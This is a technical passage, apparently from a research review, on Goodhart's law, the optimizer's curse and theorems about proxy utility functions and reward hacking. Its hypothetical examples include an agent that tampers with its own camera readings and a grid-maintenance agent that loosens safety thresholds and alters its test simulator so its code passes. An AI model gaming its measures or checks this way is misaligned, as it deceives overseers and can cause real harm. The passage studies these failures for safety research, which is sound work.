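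In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score on a measure also selects for noise, the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player, because height is only part of what makes someone good.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which designers checked the measure. Suppose the delivery robot's designers test it at speeds *v* of 1 to 5 km/h and find that customers' satisfaction rises by about 10 points per km/h. The true relationship is 10*v* − 0.02*v*³, but the second term never exceeds 2.5 points in the tests, so the designers leave it out. If the robot can travel at up to 25 km/h, it will choose 25 km/h. The designers' formula gives 250 points at that speed,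 but the true value is −62.5. The measuring instrument can also fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds faster than they were built for.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an agent acts on something that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a *reward model*, a system trained to predict human ratings, may learn to score long answers highly. A language model trained on those scores can then write longer answers that are no more informative.

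*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The number of dead cobras had been a reasonable measure of pest control until the reward made breeding them profitable.

These mechanisms often occur together. Only the first is unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact, and it is also the easiest to calculate.

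### Selecting on noise, in numbers

Suppose the true utilities of an agent's options follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores each option as its true utility plus independent normal noise with the same standard deviation. The two variances add, so the proxy scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest proxy score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. True utility and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The option that scores 4.6 therefore has a true utility of about 2.3.

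| Number of options | Best proxy score | True utility of that option | Highest true utility available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between the score and the true utility widens as the agent searches more options, but the true utility keeps rising. An agent that knows only the proxy scores cannot do better than take the highest. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* therefore objects that this mechanism is just the irreducible error of an imperfect measure, whereas people usually invoke Goodhart's law when something unexpected goes wrong. The objection is reasonable for noise like this, but with other kinds of error, choosing the highest score can achieve nothing or do harm.

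### The optimizer's curse

An agent with a perfectly specified utility function can still get worse results than it predicted if its estimates are rough. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the errors in the estimates average zero. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

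*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes figures from Russell and Norvig's textbook for choosing among options that are in fact equally good. With three options, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about two standard deviations. The shortfall is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest, but a mistake in Smith and Winkler's simulation, which they corrected in 2007, exaggerated this effect. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported.

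Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is the overestimate, and that the choice itself need not be bad. But the overestimate can cause a bad choice when the agent compares uncertain options with one it knows well. Suppose the delivery robot knows that one route is worth exactly 80 points. It also has 30 untested routes, each really worth 75, which it estimates with errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 30 estimates will be about 85, so the robot will usually choose an untested route over the better one.

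Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which describes what the agent expected before making the estimate. If the prior and the errors are both normal, Bayes' rule gives

revised estimate = *m* + *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²) × (estimate − *m*)

Here *m* is the prior mean, *s* is the spread of true values that the agent expects, and *e* is the standard deviation of the errors. The fraction is always below 1, so the formula pulls every estimate towards *m*. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. If all the options have the same prior and the same *e*, their order stays the same. The order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others, as with the tested and untested routes.

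The remedy depends on accurate assumptions. Suppose the robot's designers correctly set *m* to 75 for untested routes. If they expect true values to vary by about 3 points, an estimate of 85 shrinks to 77.6, and the robot takes the route it knows. If they expect a spread of 10 points, the estimate shrinks only to 83, and the robot still makes the mistake. The designers also need to know whether the errors are related. If the map omits roadworks that affect all 30 routes, every estimate is too high by a similar amount, and comparing the estimates will not reveal the error.

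*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule can handle it. The rule is harder to apply to a proxy utility than to estimates for a route. Designers can drive a route several times to learn how far off their estimates are, but they have no written version of the true utility to compare the proxy with.

### Heavy-tailed errors

So far the errors have followed a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Extreme values are more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, where the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Financial returns are an example.

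The table compares two proxies. In each case, true utility is normally distributed, the error is independent of it, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal for one proxy and heavy-tailed for the other, with a density that falls as 1/*x*⁴ for large *x* (a rescaled Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Proxy score | Expected true utility, normal error | Expected true utility, heavy-tailed error |
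|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Both proxies have a correlation of 0.71 with true utility. The proxy with heavy-tailed error has the smaller mean absolute error (0.64 against 0.80) and is more informative at low scores. Above a score of about 3 on that proxy, however, options with higher scores are worse on average.

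This happens because an option can score high through high true utility or through a large error. With normal error, a score of 10 turns up about once in a trillion options, and it almost always combines a large error with high true utility, because neither is likely to be large enough alone. With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 10 turns up about once in 4,500 options, and nearly all of these have ordinary true utility and a very large error.

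Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. They considered options whose proxy score is above some threshold, and asked what happens to their average true utility as the threshold rises without limit. It falls back to the average for all options, so selection gains nothing, if three conditions hold:

- The error is independent of true utility.
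- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail.
- True utility has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

The result reverses if the error has a very light tail, as a normal distribution does. Average true utility then rises without limit too, as long as the error is independent of true utility and true utility has a finite mean but no upper limit.

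Their paper also covers *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a language model to score well on a reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, proportional to the *KL divergence* between the trained model and the original, which measures how much their output probabilities differ. They hope this will keep the model close to the kinds of answers for which the reward model is reliable.

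If rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can earn a very high average reward with almost no penalty. Suppose one in a billion of the original model's answers scores above 1,000. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original, gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.15. Suppose also that the chance of exceeding a score falls as the cube of the score, so that one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. A model that gives those answers once in 100,000 times also gains about 10 points, but its divergence is only 0.0003. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the answers are no more useful than before. This part of the argument holds even if the error is not independent of true utility.

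The proof shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training would increase both the reward and the divergence. They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that one of the reward models scored unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. This is good evidence against an easy exploit of this kind in that model, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

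### Errors that depend on true utility

A proxy can be unsafe even when its error has light tails. Other researchers have observed true performance falling as models optimise a learned reward, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the error is related to true utility.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility is again normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for every option worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the mediocre options in between, it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of true utility and has a light tail. But an option that scores 8 is either really worth 8, which happens less than once in a quadrillion options, or a mediocre option with an error of about 7, which is far more common. However strict the selection becomes, the average true utility of the selected options never rises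 above a fixed level. Kwa and colleagues give this level as 0, but it should be 1, because the mediocre options closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Their conclusion that further selection stops helping still holds.

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a worse case, in which large errors occur mostly in options with low true utility. True utility cannot be negative and averages 1 across all options. If the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*², the options that score above 100 have an average true utility of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail, where that chance falls as 1/*x*³, their average is about 0.000001. The lighter tail makes selection more harmful here because a large error is even stronger evidence that the option is bad.

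Designers therefore need to know which options have the large errors, as well as how common those errors are. Error and true utility can become related when the proxy omits an attribute that competes with the others for the same resources, or when the agent changes the measurement directly.

### Altering the readings

A teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything improves the measure but doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as a form of causal Goodhart called *metric manipulation*. A machine whose utility function depends only on its sensor readings has a similar reason to manipulate those readings.

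Suppose a cleaning robot gets 100 points if its camera shows a clean floor at the end of an hour. Cleaning the floor gives it a 95% chance of this, so the expected utility is 95. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens gives it a 100% chance, so the expected utility is 100. The robot may correctly believe that the floor is still dirty, but its utility function depends only on what the camera shows.

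Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a general version of this problem in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations, and argued that a highly capable agent that maximises reward would use it. Making the agent more intelligent does not help, because a better model of the world also helps it find ways to alter its observations.

Bill Hibbard proposed a solution in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent first uses its observations and actions to learn a model of its environment. It then calculates utility from the environment's state in that model instead of from the observations. When the cleaning robot considers covering its camera, its model predicts a clean image and a dirty floor. Because the utility function refers to the floor, this plan scores 0 and cleaning scores 95.

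The designers have to specify "dirt on the floor" before they know what the learned model will look like, so their description has to identify the right part of whatever model the agent learns. Hibbard accepted that such descriptions rest on assumptions about the environment and will not work in every possible one, but he expected them to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. He supported the proposal with two worked examples.

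A learned model may not have a separate, labelled variable for dirt. If the designers look for the part of the model that best matches the camera images, they may pick out dirt in the image rather than dirt on the floor. The two match unless someone covers the lens, so ordinary data cannot distinguish them. The designers would need examples in which the image and the floor differ, and an independent way to check the floor.

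The optimizer's curse also applies to the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that some unusual action will leave the floor clean, the robot is likely to choose that action because of the error. Hibbard's proposal does not correct a utility function that describes the wrong state of the world, so Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner would still bring in dirt to clean up.

### When a proxy survives optimisation

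Designers often defend a proxy because it correlates with what they want. This is a good defence if true utility and the error are jointly normal, because any positive correlation then means that expected true utility rises without limit as the proxy score rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*, but point out that the correlation between proxy and true utility still shrinks towards zero among the top scorers. Designers who looked only at the top scorers might wrongly conclude that the proxy had stopped working.

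When the error is heavy-tailed, even a very high correlation between the proxy and the true goal can be misleading. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a rough limit on how selective an agent can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. If the error is normal instead, their approximation implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the agent selects about the best one in 50 billion.

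A proxy is therefore more likely to remain useful under optimisation if its errors have light tails and are unrelated to true utility. The agent also has to stay within the range where designers have checked the proxy, and it must not be able to raise the score without achieving the goal. A correlation measured on ordinary options provides little evidence about whether these conditions hold.

Designers can sometimes make the tail lighter by capping the proxy, but the cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where profits are heavy-tailed. If the agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain gain or loss, it has no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses.

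Designers can check a proxy more directly by measuring the true utility of its highest-scoring options with a slower, more reliable method. If true utility keeps rising as the selection gets stricter, the proxy is still useful at that level. The check provides no evidence about stricter selection than the designers tried, and it can become out of date once the agent starts to change its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of a recommendation system that alters its users' preferences, and argue that such feedback can create heavy-tailed errors that no test on a fixed dataset would reveal.

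## What is proved about incomplete utility functions

Designers seldom know how large a proxy's errors are or where they occur, so they cannot easily check whether optimising it will still give good results. Several researchers have therefore assumed only that a proxy is incomplete or slightly wrong, and proved that optimising it can do severe harm. Some of their theorems cover every proxy of a certain kind, while others show only that at least one harmful proxy exists.

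### Attributes that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models designers who leave something they care about out of an agent's utility function. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, and true utility U rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so the agent can only reach states *s* with C(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute *i* has a lower bound *b*ᵢ. The agent is given a proxy utility function that covers only J of the attributes, where J < L. It moves the world through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, which is the only assumption about how the agent searches.

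The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

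Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7. The squares already add up to 100, so the system can raise revenue and engagement only by lowering diversity and well-being. The table shows what happens if it keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal to well-being.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy utility | True utility |
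|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up a little diversity yields about seven times as much revenue. The exchange is one for one when all four attributes are at 5, and by the time diversity has dropped to 1, the revenue gained is only a seventh of the diversity given up. The proxy does not count the loss of diversity, so the system keeps trading. Gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy utility lowers true utility by nearly 1.9 points.

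Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles in some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

The theorem does not imply that the final state is worse than the starting one. If the designers had added up three of the four attributes, the system would still have driven the fourth to 0, but true utility would have ended at 17.3, above the initial 16.

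### When the loss has no floor

The second theorem gives a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy can become arbitrarily harmful. The sum of squares cannot illustrate it, because the theorem allows very negative attributes, and a well-being of −5 would use as many resources as a well-being of 5. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a simpler example that works. People care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, true utility is *x* + *y*, and the agent can reach only states with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone. The outcome depends on how low beauty can go:

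| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, so the agent pays more and more beauty for almost nothing.

The condition in the theorem is that for every number *u*, the set

{*s* : C(*s*) ≤ 0 and U(*s*) ≥ *u*}

is *compact*, which means that it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. If the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, it therefore reaches a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. The set ignores the lower bounds on the attributes.

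Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every attribute it omits and every level *u*, there is a number B such that full optimisation of the proxy brings true utility down to *u* or less whenever the attribute's lower bound is below B.

Compactness leads to harm because the feasible states worth at least *u* form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy utility. The agent can exceed that proxy utility by lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise the proxy, provided the attribute's lower bound is low enough. The state it reaches is then worth less than *u*, because its proxy utility is higher than that of any state worth at least *u*.

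The condition rules out cases where a trade stays worthwhile forever. In Neth's counterexample, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Giving up a unit of *x* lowers true utility by 1 but allows another unit of *y*, which raises it by 2, so the proxy and true utility rise together however far the agent goes. In the content example, by contrast, each further trade brings less benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that shrinking benefits are enough for compactness if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, the ratio of an attribute's marginal utility to its marginal cost falls to 0, and the marginal costs stay above some fixed level.

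The theorem also depends on the agent's freedom to lower the omitted attributes. If the agent could hold them constant, and the proxy matched true utility at those levels, every gain in the proxy would be a real gain. The content system would then be safe but useless from its starting point, because keeping diversity and well-being at 7 would leave no resources for anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse designers who update the proxy during use.

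Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. The first is that it doesn't guarantee harm, since the lower bounds may stop the agent early. When beauty cannot fall below 0, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25 if happiness and beauty both start at 2, but falls from 6 to 4.25 if they both start at 3.

The compactness condition also excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Neth passes the sum *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Every state is then worth at least 0, so the set of feasible states worth at least 0 extends to infinity and the condition fails. But the curve leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the agent still sacrifices all the beauty it can.

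Neth's alternative assumes that no feasible state with the highest true utility has every omitted attribute at its minimum. The first theorem then implies that if an agent settles in a state, that state is not one of the best. This assumption covers more utility functions than compactness does, but the conclusion is weaker, because an agent can fall short of the best state without making things worse. None of these results establishes how long the damage takes.

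### Proxies that respond to every attribute

Neth also points out that leaving out attributes is only one way to simplify a utility function. Designers who don't know the right weights might add up all the attributes without weights, or use something that merely correlates with their goal.

Errors in the weights can be much less harmful than omissions. Suppose the designers of the content system include all four attributes but give diversity and well-being too little weight. The best state for the proxy then has attributes in proportion to the weights:

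| Weight on diversity and well-being | Final true utility |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 20 |
| 0.5 | 19.0 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 |
| 0 (omitted) | 14.1 |

The system loses only 1 point out of 20 when the weights are half the correct size, but it ends up below its starting value of 16 when they are a tenth of the correct size.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves how low true utility *U* can fall when an agent optimizes a proxy that rises with every attribute that *U* rises with, but may trade them off differently. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states from which the agent cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. If the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind drives true utility to *η* or below if and only if the frontier contains a state *s* with U(*s*) ≤ *η*.

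An agent maximizing a proxy that rises with every attribute always ends on the frontier, because anywhere else it could still raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues show that for any point on the frontier, there is a proxy whose single best state is that point. In the content example, the worst points on the frontier have one attribute at 10 and the rest at 0. Maximizing a proxy that rises with all four attributes can therefore leave true utility as low as 10, but no lower, even though the feasible states include one with a true utility of 0.

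Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One proxy that rises with both is highest when the restaurant buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction completely. A total catastrophe, in which the agent reaches the worst feasible state, can happen only if that state lies on the frontier, which they call possible but "not terribly natural".

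### Unhackable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a natural safety requirement is that a policy that scores better on the proxy must never do worse on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy with this property *unhackable*. If J(*π*) is the expected return of a policy *π*, a proxy is hackable when the agent has two policies *π* and *π*′ with

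J_proxy(*π*) > J_proxy(*π*′) and J_true(*π*) < J_true(*π*′)

It might seem that designers could get an unhackable proxy by ignoring fine distinctions. Suppose the delivery robot makes a single choice among three actions, and the proxy checks only whether the parcel arrives:

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel intact | 10 | 10 |
| Deliver it damaged | 4 | 10 |
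| Do not deliver it | 0 | 0 |

If the robot always takes the same action, the proxy is unhackable, because it treats two of the actions as equal but never ranks any pair the wrong way round. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can follow a *stochastic* policy, which chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities. A robot that delivers intact parcels 80% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing averages 8 on both measures. A robot that always delivers damaged parcels scores higher on the proxy (10) but lower on the true reward (4).

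Skalse and colleagues show that this problem is general when the agent can use any stochastic policy. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is linear. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times the expected number of times the policy does so, with later visits discounted.

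A policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function has one direction in that space in which its return rises fastest. If this direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some other direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. When every stochastic policy is available, the agent can change its policy slightly in that direction.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the exact condition that the set of policies must contain an *open set*, meaning that it includes some policy along with every sufficiently small change to it. The result fails for finite sets of policies. For any true reward, and any finite set of policies whose visit counts don't all lie on one straight line, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant across the policies nor equivalent to the true reward. The paper adds the requirement about the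 line to correct the original theorem. Along a line, every reward function that isn't constant ranks the policies in one order or its reverse, so a proxy that isn't constant can't give equal value to policies that the true reward separates.

Later papers often drop the restriction on the set of policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, and Cross and colleagues report that essentially no unhackable pairs exist. Both claims are too strong without that restriction. A real computer can store only finitely many policies, so strictly speaking an unhackable proxy exists for it, but the theorem does not show that designers could find that proxy or that it would be useful.

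The definition also doesn't measure how much harm training will do. If the robot's proxy gave 9 points for a damaged parcel instead of 10, it would still be hackable, because always damaging parcels would beat the policy that averages 8. But an agent that maximised this proxy would deliver every parcel intact, as the designers want. The original proxy is unhackable for a robot that always takes the same action, but that robot could damage every parcel and still get the top score.

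Some researchers therefore compare only the policies that matter to them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the original definition as particularly strict and proves a guarantee for only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for its proxy.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum for how much designers would have to tell an agent to make it safe. The agent knows its environment well and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designers fix this reward in advance, and it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieves it.

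Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could correct this fault once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

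They define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average result of a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designers' wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with a random controller falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average result when a capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about the designers' wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be much worse than V₀, because the agent would skilfully rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two benchmarks.

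Their first theorem states that if the agent's average result is at least V†, then

I(*r*; *r̂*) ≥ (1 / *p*) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + *σ*/2)

The left side is the *mutual information* between the true reward *r* and the proxy *r̂*, in bits. If the agent constructs the proxy from a message of fixed length, the mutual information cannot exceed that length. On the right, *p* is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the result when the agent maximises the uninformed reward.

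A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/*p* groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in most groups. Each group requires about D bits, and information about one group does not help with another.

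Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan. Someone who writes a shopping list without knowing what the shop has in stock must include alternatives. If each item is in stock one time in 100, the list needs about 100 acceptable items.

The table applies the formula for this simplified case, assuming that the agent must reach a safe outcome 90% of the time.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Chance that an outcome is attainable | Minimum information |
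|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8,500 bits (1 kilobyte) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 8.5 billion bits (1 gigabyte) |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in a billion | 89 billion bits (11 gigabytes) |

A yes-or-no comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so collecting a gigabyte this way would take more than one answer from every person on Earth. But designers can also convey what people want through text. Language models already train on far more than 11 gigabytes of text, though much of it has little to do with people's preferences.

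Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement for the coding agent. A full record of one outcome might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their records are. If half of all records were safe, one bit would be enough to pick out a safe one. The terabyte estimate therefore holds only if safe records make up almost as small a share of all records as a single record does. This could be true among all possible strings of sensor data, since nearly all of them are noise, but then a short rule against noise could exclude most of the unsafe ones.

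The theorem does not account for such rules, because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. Under this assumption, an agent that learned that a 60-minute blackout was bad would have learned nothing about a 61-minute blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but *p* is now the chance of reaching the cell that is easiest to reach. Reaching some outcome in a cell is easier than reaching one exact outcome, so the bound is usually smaller.

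They argue that it would still be huge for the coding agent. Their calculation assumes that each policy's outcome is certain and that the outcomes within a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. The second assumption is hard to accept for broad cells. An agent could hardly ever bring about one exact record of next year's electricity supply, but it could probably achieve "no major blackout" in most environments. If even one cell is attainable in nearly every environment, *p* is close to 1 and the bound drops to D alone, which was between 8 and 90 bits in the table.

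The theorems therefore show that safety requires extensive specification when the designers' wishes follow few general rules. They do not establish how well people's actual wishes generalise. They also apply to agents that optimise fully, and Marklund and colleagues have a separate result for agents with limited capabilities.

### One wrong value at a railway junction

Cross and colleagues also prove results about proxies that are almost entirely correct. In their setup, researchers train an agent until its utility function passes a test of closeness to the true one, then let it optimise without limit. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if this optimisation drives expected true utility to its lowest possible value, whatever method the agent uses.

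In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states |X|, and both utility functions run from 0 to 1 on a shared scale. The proxy passes the test if it differs from true utility in at most a fraction *β* of the states. As long as people don't value all states equally and rate none of them a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when

*β* ≥ 1 / |X|

The proof uses a proxy utility function that is correct for every state except the worst one, which is given a utility of 1. An agent that optimises this proxy will head for the worst state.

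In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight on or turn. Unnecessary turns delay the trains, and if both turn, they crash.

| Trains | True utility | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

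The proxy is right about three states out of four, so it passes any test that allows a quarter of the values to be wrong. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, and a test would have to allow no errors to reject a proxy that is wrong about just one of them. With 20 switches there are about a million states to check.

If people gave some states the maximum utility of 1, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about those states too, because no state can score above 1. For example, if true utility were 1 when both trains went straight, the proxy would have to be wrong about two states instead of one. When people assign at least three different values, the threshold rises to (k + 1)/|X|, where k is the number of states with a true utility of 1.

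This test counts every error equally, so a wrong value for a crash matters no more than a wrong value for a short delay. Researchers who knew that crashes were the main danger would check the crash state first and find the fault. The theorem is more worrying when nobody has thought of the worst states.

The second model has a continuous state space, and its test allows small differences. A proxy passes if, at a state drawn at random from some probability density, the chance that it differs from true utility by more than *α* is below *β*. Both functions must be continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. Cross and colleagues prove that for every true utility function and every *α* and *β* between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes this test.

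The construction adds a thin spike to the true utility function at its worst state and makes some smaller adjustments. If the spike covers a millionth of the probability, a test of 10,000 random states has a 99% chance of missing it. A sufficiently powerful optimiser will find the spike because it is the highest point of the modified function.

Cross and colleagues admit that this proxy is "not particularly natural". They expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with what people want. Their theorem shows that a proxy can pass the test and still lead to catastrophe, but not how likely training is to produce a function with such a spike.

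### From possible harm to likely harm

To estimate that probability, researchers would need to know which proxies training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, and almost any function can be made simple by choosing a suitable language.

A preference for simple functions would probably make an isolated spike at the worst state less likely, because the spike adds detail to an otherwise correct function and makes most descriptions of it longer. The same preference would probably make designers more likely to leave out community well-being, since omitting it simplifies the function. They also have a practical reason to omit it, because well-being is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is therefore more relevant to ordinary design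 mistakes than the spike is. The result also covers every incomplete proxy, although the amount of harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall.

Small errors can also arise naturally. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give some reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. In its example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward M but commits the agent to a very long wait in an ordinary state. The proxy wrongly gives M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal. If M is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the real goal yields about 0.1 per step while staying at the instrumental goal yields 5, so an agent that maximises the proxy never leaves the instrumental goal.

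People make a similar mistake when they treat money or publications as valuable in themselves, so designers could plausibly build this error into a proxy. The damage depends on the environment. If the wait were only ten steps, pursuing the real goal would earn about 9 per step and the error would do no harm.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should not wait for a reliable estimate. They start with what they call the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, the belief that a trained model actually satisfies the objective it was trained on. They divide the gap between the trained model and the ideal one into three parts:

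total error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because the network cannot represent the ideal function exactly, estimation error because the training data are limited, and optimisation error because training stops before it reaches the best fit. None of these can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. For example, a vision model trained mostly on images of insects on leaves may fail to recognise an insect on an unusual background.

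Any misspecification of the objective adds to these errors. Maier and colleagues argue that without a mathematical description of the combined gap, developers cannot tell a harmless gap from one that becomes disastrous under strong optimisation, or predict how much optimisation would be disastrous. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation.

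The argument gives a good reason for caution, but Maier and colleagues go further and suggest that disaster under strong optimisation is plausibly the default. They reason that a better result requires narrow conditions, which real gaps are unlikely to meet. They do not prove this claim, which depends on the same unknown distribution of proxies.

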